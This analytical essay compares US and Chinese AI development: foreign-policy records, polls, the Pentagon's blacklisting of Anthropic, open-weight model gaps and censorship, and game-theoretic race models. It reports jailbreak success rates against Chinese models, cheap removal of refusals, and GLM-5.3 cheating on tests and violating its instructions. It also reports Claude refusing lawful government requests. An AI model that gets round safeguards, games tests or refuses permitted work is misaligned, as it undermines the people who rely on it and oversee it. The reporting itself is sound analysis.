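Democracy ratings do not measure what a country does abroad. The American journalist Robert Wright takes up this question in "Winning the AI race could be bad", a February 2026 essay for his newsletter Nonzero. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that China's authoritarian system would make a Chinese victory alarming. He then asks why an American victory should not be alarming too, in a different way.

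Wright judges both countries by whether they obey the United Nations Charter, which forbids unprovoked attacks on other states. By his count, China has not launched a military assault on a sovereign country since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Since then, the United States has invaded Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 2003, bombed Serbia in 1999, and killed Iran's top military commander and nine other people in a 2020 strike in Iraq. Under Trump, it bombed Iran in June 2025 and invaded Venezuela in January 2026. When Wright wrote, American forces were gathering for another attack on Iran, and the United States then went to war there. He leaves out cases he considers arguable, such as Syria and Libya, and separately mentions economic pressure, including a blockade of Cuba.

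Wright asks whether an alien who had watched the Earth for fifty years would obviously expect China to do more damage than the United States with a technology that gave it control of the world.

His list is accurate about large attacks but leaves out some smaller acts of Chinese violence. In 1988 Chinese forces killed 64 Vietnamese in a fight over a reef in the South China Sea. In 2020 they killed 20 Indian soldiers in a brawl on the Himalayan border. An international tribunal ruled in 2016 that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights over most of the South China Sea. China rejected the ruling, and its coastguard has since rammed Philippine boats and fired water cannon at them. China also threatens to take Taiwan by force. It put heavy tariffs on Australian wine and barley to punish Australia after the Australian government called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19.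 These actions are serious, but they have killed far fewer people than the Iraq war.

Counting violations of the Charter also treats very different actions alike. The bombing of Serbia was meant to stop attacks on Kosovo's Albanians, and someone who thinks it was illegal may still be glad it happened. The United States had overwhelming power in western Europe and Japan after 1945, and it helped build prosperous democracies there that often defy it. France and Germany, for example, opposed the invasion of Iraq and suffered little for it.

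China may have avoided wars abroad because it was weak, which is a bigger problem for Wright's argument. For most of the time since 1979, it could not have invaded a distant country even if it had wanted to. Its conduct where it is much stronger than the people it faces is more informative. In the South China Sea it has used force short of war to take what it wants. In Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong, where nobody can stop it, it has been far harsher. We can only guess whether it would treat foreigners it conquered as it treats Uyghurs, or distant foreigners as it treats its trading partners today.

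We know more about how the United States uses dominance than about how China would, because the United States has already spent decades as the strongest country in the world. According to Monteiro, it was at war for more than half of the years from 1990 to 2011. People far from both countries have had much more reason to fear American bombs than Chinese ones. This record is good evidence that American democracy does not prevent wars of choice, but it is not evidence that a dominant China would start fewer of them.

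Wright's argument works only if "values" means how a country treats foreigners, and by that measure the American record gives no reason for confidence. Wright accepts that his argument doesn't address the fear of a permanent dictatorship, which is about constraints on power. He thinks both dangers are real, but that Americans overstate one and understate the other. He thinks Washington should talk to Beijing, with international governance of AI as the long-term aim.

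### What people in other countries think

People outside both countries have the most at stake in this comparison. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports results from 25 countries. A median of 37 percent of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 48 percent did not. For China, 27 percent did and 60 percent did not. The European Union was trusted more than either, with 53 percent trusting it and 34 percent not. Even in the surveyed countries outside the EU, a median of 48 percent trusted it.

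Foreigners prefer America to China, but more of them distrust America than trust it. These opinions fit the view that nobody should have a decisive lead at least as well as the view that America should.

The question was about regulation, so some people may have been judging competence rather than good intentions. The survey is also getting old. According to IT-Online, the interviews took place between January and June 2025, before the United States bombed Iran, captured Venezuela's president or cut foreigners off from Fable 5. The AI Index for 2026 still used the same figures. Opinion of China may improve over time, since younger adults trusted it more than older adults did in 19 of the countries.

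Americans are also divided by party. Among Republicans and Republican-leaning people, 54 percent trusted the US government to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and Democratic-leaning people.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Whether American institutions can limit the government's own use of AI became a practical question in 2026, when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic.

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account of what followed. In September 2025 the Pentagon asked for Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth,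 the defence secretary, gave the company three days to drop those too, and it refused.

In early March Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which stops military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's account of the Pentagon's reasons, which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave in a memorandum. Michael objected that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and parameters. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás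 Maduro. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable its software during a mission. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) adds that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Commanders could not be sure that it would do a lawful task when they needed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later fixed those refusals. A soldier might still reasonably worry that Claude would refuse something else.

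A democratic principle also supports the Pentagon's position. Voters elect the president and Congress, not Dario Amodei, so it is odd for a supplier to forbid the armed forces to do something the law allows.

Anthropic replied that today's models are not reliable enough to pick targets on their own, and that large-scale AI surveillance would threaten Americans' privacy. "All lawful uses" is a weak limit if the law is out of date. In the January essay that The Decoder describes, Amodei noted that the Constitution already forbids mass surveillance but warned that AI could create situations the law was not designed for. For example, government agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers, and AI could combine those records into a file on every citizen.

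Two courts reached different results because Hegseth had used two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, set aside one designation. She found that it violated Anthropic's freedom of speech and that the Pentagon had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company. In September a court of appeals in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a broader law from 2018. That law covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product to stop it from working. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions.

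Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to cover sabotage and deception, not a supplier that stated its restrictions openly and enforced them honestly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Trump nominated both judges in the majority and that George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, nominated Henderson.

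Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

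Some of this supports the American side. Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon, explained why in public, sued, and won in one of two courts. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same to the People's Liberation Army. Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business, but it survived. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest initial public offering ever.

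But the limits came from a contract and depend on one company's willingness to insist on them. The Pentagon can avoid them by buying from someone else. Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, because the cases were about which suppliers it may exclude. Congress could make the limits more durable by writing them into law, but it has not done so.

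The restriction on surveillance also protected only Americans. Amodei approves of using AI surveillance against autocracies, and Anthropic, the company that resisted most, had no dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance of foreigners.

### If values change after the lead is won

A lead that lasted for decades would outlast the government that won it, so America's values when it gained the lead would matter less than its values afterwards. The United States' V-Dem democracy score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, so the 2023 score was not a reliable guide to the country's rating even two years later.

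Democracies sometimes recover. Nord and colleagues count ten countries that in 2025 were reversing an earlier slide towards autocracy. In Mauritius, for instance, voters in 2024 replaced a government that had censored the media and tapped phones until the country no longer counted as a democracy. But such recoveries need officials, police and soldiers who accept the result. If AI made it possible to rule without their cooperation, as Aschenbrenner and Anthropic fear, a country that lost its democracy might never get it back.

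Even a small risk that a dominant United States would become a dictatorship grows large if it recurs often enough and the change is permanent. Nobody knows the real risk, but suppose it were 5 percent in each four-year presidential term. The chance that the country would still be a democracy after ten terms, or 40 years, would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. With a 10 percent risk per term, it would be about 35 percent, and with a 1 percent risk, about 90 percent.

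The same reasoning applies more strongly to China, which is already the kind of dictatorship the United States might become. If AI made dictatorship permanent, a dominant Communist Party would have almost no chance of giving way to a freer government. So if one of the two countries had to hold such power, the United States would be more likely to face limits on its use, for as long as American institutions lasted. This advantage is smaller for people outside both countries, because they could not vote in American elections and their own governments would have lost the power to resist.

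Whether American power would be used better depends largely on what the United States does before it has a decisive lead. Amodei's proposed laws against domestic surveillance, propaganda and one person's control of a drone army would reduce that lead only slightly. They would also be easier to pass while the government still needs soldiers, voters and allies.

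## Chinese open-weight models and the values they carry

Chinese companies already publish models that trail the best American ones by months, and anyone can download them. This casts doubt on whether either country can get a decisive lead, which people assume when they compare how America and China would use one. The best-known makers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM). Kimi K3 ranked third in the world soon after it came out in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), but had fallen to ninth by mid-September.

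### Measuring the gap

Three organisations estimate the gap in months. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of general ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), part of the US Commerce Department, also covers several fields but uses some private tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Two further estimates concern Z.ai's models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both general ability and hacking, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch's hacking index to the newer GLM-5.3.

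| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average (from 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
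| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI uses test results to estimate each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ, assuming that the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It converts ability into points, so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds more than 12 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4 Pro performs most like GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

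In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and the private ones are hard to train for. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on the mathematics tests, close to GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating software into other programming languages, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants America to be ahead, but Epoch AI and the British institute get broadly similar results.

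Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 percent, from Stanford's AI Index. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst found a similar gap on the LiveBench test, 3 percent in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The best American model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's scored 81.1. Converting such a difference into months requires knowing how long American models took to gain the last few points.

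The same scores can also give different estimates of the gap in months. A Chinese model usually scores between two American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 argues that matching it to either one overstates or understates the gap, and prefers to fit a smooth line through all the results.

A gap of four to eight months is therefore a fair summary for 2026. It applies only to released models, and American companies may have better ones they have not released.

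### What a few months are worth

Fast copying leaves a country little time to turn an advance into lasting dominance, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. The partners who received it in April 2026 used their head start to find more than 10,000 software weaknesses. By the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models had arrived. They work for Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to describe a free competitor as dangerous, but they also say GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

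The five-month lead was long enough to fix many programs, but it did not give America control over anyone. A less scrupulous owner could have used the time to break into foreign networks and stay there, so even a short lead can be dangerous.

A country that follows another in AI may have an equally good model but far fewer chips to run it on. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* in Scientific American. Publishing a model lets customers run it on their own machines but does not give the Chinese government more chips. If an army needs a million copies of a model working at once, a rival that can run only 100,000 is still far behind.

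### Two kinds of strength

Colin Kahl, who led Pentagon policy under Biden, argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026) that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance. He expects an asymmetric bipolarity in which American companies keep their lead in the most advanced AI services, while Chinese companies sell slightly weaker, cheaper AI around the world and build it into machines, factories and infrastructure.

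Kahl had given some of the numbers behind this view two months earlier, in the podcast *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025). He said that about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI compute was in the United States or run by American companies, that China had about 15 percent, and that the best Chinese chips were 60 to 70 percent as good as those Nvidia made in 2022. He therefore puts the American lead at months in models and years in chips. He thinks China is much closer, or ahead, in most other parts of the competition, such as putting AI to use in physical industries.

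Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese models. In the British tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far. The price advantage is smaller against cheap American models. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests. Its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

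Drexel also doubts that either side will dominate, and he asks how the competition would then shape the values in AI. He describes three models:

- **Breakaway dominance.** One country gets so far ahead that its values spread with its power, as British law and language spread during the industrial revolution.
- **Encoded values.** Developers build values into the technology, and other countries import them with it. Chinese regulations require AI to "uphold core socialist values".
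- **Emergent control regimes.** Rivals gradually agree on rules for the most dangerous uses because each benefits, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons.

Drexel thinks Washington pays too much attention to the first model and too little to the others. American AI could stay slightly better and still lose most of the world to cheap Chinese AI. He wants a presidential council or a congressional commission to work out what democratic AI should be for. He also thinks a country gains by proposing workable controls. Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, won America goodwill, and pushed the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors abroad.

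Drexel's best example of encoded values partly undermines his argument. American engineers designed an open internet, and China turned it into a tool of censorship. He concludes that a technology keeps its values only if somebody defends them. If so, people who download a Chinese model may be able to change its values too.

### Could the gap widen?

The gap between American and Chinese models might be about to grow in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter rules on renting chips abroad and better defences against distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases because it could not get enough chips. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Less than two months earlier, Bloomberg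 Intelligence had called the gap the smallest ever. The change was probably smaller than it looks, because the two comparisons use different tests and Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in a way that lowered the Chinese models' scores somewhat.

Companies are shifting compute towards post-training, which improves a model after it has learned from huge amounts of text, and this also favours the side with more money. Qian cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 5 percent of their compute for post-training in early 2024 and will use about 55 percent by late 2026. Post-training needs specialised data that Chinese laboratories still find hard to produce at home. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

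The case for a much wider gap depends on AI that does AI research, which would let the side with more compute progress faster. The leader could also keep its best system for internal use, and rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query. Rivals have kept close since 2023 to companies that sell access to their best models within months, which is little evidence that they could keep close to a leader that stopped selling access.

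Even a nine-month lead is shorter than the minimum Anthropic wants. Kahl and Drexel are therefore right about the present, but their forecasts depend on AI research not speeding up so much that the same lead becomes decisive.

### Political content

Several studies have found Chinese state censorship in Chinese models. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, questions in four languages and measured the share of the Communist Party's talking points that its answers agreed with. The share was about 26 percent in Chinese, as high as for DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7 percent in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. Chinese speakers, including those in Taiwan and Singapore, would therefore get much more propaganda from Kimi than most foreigners would.

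In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer about a third of them, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 percent. Users notice a refusal and can look elsewhere, but an answer that leaves something out may mislead them.

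Political training can also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that 19 percent of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its tests had serious security flaws. When the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 percent. CrowdStrike suspected an accidental side effect of the training rather than deliberate sabotage.

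American models also reflect political values. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl, Alexander Rogiers and colleagues asked models from several countries to describe about 4,000 political figures, and then asked how favourable each description was. Western models gave more favourable descriptions of people who support liberal values such as human rights and equality, while Chinese models gave more favourable descriptions of people who support a state-directed economy. The results also varied with the language of the question and among American models. Google's Gemini, for instance, was more progressive than the rest.

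*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of American models with Pew surveys of 60 groups of Americans. Models trained with human feedback leaned towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. If Americans disagree with the political views in American models, foreigners have even less reason to treat those models as neutral.

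But a company's outlook is different from a government's orders. An American who dislikes Gemini's political slant can choose a competitor's model, and Gemini and its American competitors will all discuss the failures of American presidents. Chinese law requires developers to follow the Party's line. CAISI's test counts only Beijing's talking points, so it would not detect a model that repeated Washington's.

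### Does the bias survive retraining?

Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025 to remove the censorship and called the result R1 1776. Its experts listed about 300 topics that Beijing censors, and the company trained the model on 40,000 questions and factual answers about them. Perplexity reported that the new model answered such questions freely and matched the original in mathematics and reasoning.

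Can Rager, Chris Wendler and colleagues tested a smaller version of it in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), using a program that searches for subjects a model avoids. At full precision, the smaller model resisted censorship. Some refusals in line with the Party's views returned in a quantised copy, which stores its parameters less precisely so that it can run on cheaper hardware.

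Retraining can therefore remove most of the known political bias, though sometimes only superficially. It works only on subjects that somebody has thought to check, and most people use a model without retraining it. A government that wants to run Chinese models in its schools could afford to test and retrain them, but a small business probably could not.

### Safeguards against misuse

Chinese models have also been easier to misuse. In a September 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the NIST announcement that this and other weaknesses showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Nine months later his department cut foreigners off from Fable 5, which gave them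 a reason to think the same about relying on American AI.

Newer results are more mixed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten practical tasks that involved building an attack and did not state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models did.

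Kimi K3 did not refuse such work either. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders, so Kimi K3 is mainly a threat to small, badly protected networks.

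Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the test, while the same simple techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, but the security company Irregular also found problems. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, violated its instructions.

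These comparisons combine two differences, nationality and openness. Anthropic and OpenAI run extra filters on their own computers and can ban customers who misuse their models. The maker of an open-weight model, in any country, can do neither once people have their own copies. Users can also remove the model's refusals, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says doing so for GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in compute. An American open-weight model as capable as GLM-5.3 would have the same weakness. Z.ai knew that its model was dangerous. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls.

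### Free to use, impossible to recall

Despite these risks, open-weight models protect users from a sudden order like the one that took away Fable 5. UK AISI points out that they also let users keep their data private and adapt the model to their own work. American companies want these advantages too. The House committee and the Select Committee on the CCP questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that Chinese models are already common in American business, largely because no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance.

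Dean Ball of OpenAI argues that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI sells access to closed models and would lose customers in such a world.

Users can still become dependent on China, because a downloaded model soon falls behind and they will want the next one. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. It compares the situation with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to replace. The comparison exaggerates Beijing's leverage, since users can copy and modify a downloaded model, which Huawei's customers could not do with its equipment. But replacing a model can take months, and a company may not know that a product it bought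 contains a Chinese one.

Researchers at a Chinese state academy, quoted by the committee, describe the aim as "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The Trump administration wants much the same from its own AI exports. A country that can switch between American and Chinese models depends less on either. Competition between two AI powers therefore gives smaller countries some of the protection that Monteiro thought weak states lose under a single great power.

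Criminals can also use open-weight models. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, neither DeepSeek nor any government could have cut off access to it.

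## A mathematical model of the race and the dangers of racing

A laboratory that leads by only a few months has to decide how much of that time to spend on safety. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how careful a leader can be without losing its lead when a rival is close behind. People on both sides of the argument about American dominance can use the result.

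### How careful the leader can afford to be

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

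A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap *d* that is smaller than *e*. The follower can still win by taking fewer precautions, as long as its own safety level is just below *s* − *d*, where *s* is the leader's. It compares two payoffs:

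- If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- If it cuts its precautions and wins, it expects about *s* − *d*.

The follower does better by winning when *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at *s* = *d*/*e*, the highest level at which the follower won't overtake it. Going lower would add risk without helping it win. Once the gap *d* is at least as large as the enmity *e*, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

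With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.3, so the probability of disaster is 70 percent. Doubling the gap to 0.6 lowers the probability to 40 percent. Halving the enmity to 0.5 has the same effect, because 0.3/0.5 is also 0.6.

### A longer lead or less enmity

Supporters of American dominance can cite the effect of the gap, since Aschenbrenner and Anthropic claim the same effect for a long lead, while supporters of negotiation can cite the effect of enmity. Armstrong and colleagues recommended lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They did not discuss widening the lead as a policy.

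The two remedies can work against each other. Export controls lengthen the American lead, but they may also make China more hostile. If a policy doubles the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 and enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level stays at 0.6. Sharing discoveries may reduce enmity, but it may also shorten the lead.

The formula is also the same whichever country is ahead, so it supports a large lead but not specifically an American one. The gap that matters is between the first and second teams, and holding China back does not widen it if both teams are American companies.

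A lead in months can be converted into a gap in the model, which has no unit of time. If complete safety would delay a project by *T* months, a lead of *L* months is a gap of *L*/*T*. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, so suppose *T* is 24.

| Lead | Probability of disaster, enmity 1 | Probability of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (roughly the present gap) | 71% | 42% |
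| 12 months | 50% | 0% |
| 24 months | 0% | 0% |

These figures are not forecasts, because they rest on the assumption that safety rises in proportion to the time a team spends on it, and nobody knows whether it does. But the calculation also suggests that speeding up safety work would reduce the risk. If better methods cut the delay from 24 months to 12, a 7-month lead with an enmity of 1 would carry a 42 percent risk instead of 71 percent.

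### More teams and more information

In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

The case with no information is the easiest to follow. Suppose all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case lowering safety only adds a risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 2.

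| Probability of disaster | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Teams know only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Teams know everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

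More surprisingly, knowledge also tends to increase the risk. Two teams that know they are almost level both have a strong reason to cut corners, while teams that don't know where they stand can't tell whether it would help. On this view, people who publish precise estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models may be making the race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can destroy the trust that an agreement needs.

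The number of teams is different from the number of great powers. A dominant America with five competing laboratories has five teams, while a bipolar world with one national project on each side has two. The finding about teams therefore supports merging laboratories, but it doesn't show whether one country should dominate.

### What later models change

In the 2013 model, each team chooses once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

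A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. If both companies race instead of slowing to the pace of safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). They race if the rate of disaster, λ, is below that figure. A company that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival keeps racing. If λ is above this higher figure, racing forever is no longer stable, because a company does better by slowing down even if its rival doesn't. If λ is between the two figures, the companies may settle into either racing or restraint.

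For example, when α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which makes restraint easier. The low-risk case is still dangerous, because even a small constant risk makes disaster eventually certain if the race never stops.

In this model, the leader does not wait for the follower if safety research is too far behind. When restraint does work, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and then they advance together. Amodei, by contrast, wants to use part of the American lead for safety and keep the rest.

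Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information. If companies can hide their progress until they release a model, they are more tempted to cheat on an agreement to slow down. A company that secretly races for six months while its rival advances at half speed gains a lead of three months' full-speed work before anyone notices. The two results are compatible. Without an agreement, knowing that a rival is close may encourage a company to cut corners, but an agreement to slow down needs some way to detect cheating.

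In the 2013 model, a team with an enmity of 1 thinks that a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let a disaster be much worse than defeat, even for bitter rivals. Two states choose between racing, with a 15 percent chance of disaster if they win, and pausing to make their AI completely safe. A state that pauses may still win. If the two are level, the loser gets nothing and both are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, their formulas give three outcomes:

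- If a disaster costs less than about 1.6 times what a safe victory gains, both states race.
- If it costs between 1.6 and 8.9 times as much, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race if it doesn't.
- If it costs more than that, each pauses whatever the other does.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more realistic because governments increasingly fear a disaster. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. This evidence fits badly with how the Trump administration has behaved since. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

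In other models, such as the one in *To regulate or not* (2019) by Han and co-authors, careless companies move faster but bear the risk themselves. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a later game by Domingos and Han in which a safe step advances a company by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5. A company whose gamble fails loses everything it has earned, while its competitor is unharmed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates what happens if each company must always be safe or always be unsafe. Mutual caution is stable only if the unsafe choice carries at least a 52 percent risk of ruin, and mutual recklessness remains stable until that risk exceeds 92 percent. These models are a good description of a company selling a defective product, but they describe loss of control poorly because it would harm everyone.

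Fudenberg and Koh also mention two other models. In one, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, waiting gives the racers time to learn more about a risky technology. The other, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, is about rivals who are unsure of each other's strength. Roussel and colleagues say this second model supports their own finding that restraint is easier when the winner gains less over the loser. A promise to share the benefits of AI, like the one Amodei made in 2024, would make restraint easier in this way if the other side believed it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the 2013 model to study a similar promise by companies to share very large profits.

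### The Manhattan Trap

The 2013 model leaves out much of what people fear. In the model, the loser accepts defeat without attacking, nobody steals the leader's work, and disasters are always accidents rather than deliberate abuse by the winner. Enough delay also always makes the AI safe. If the best available precautions reached a safety level of only 0.8, the risk of disaster would be at least 20 percent however long the lead.

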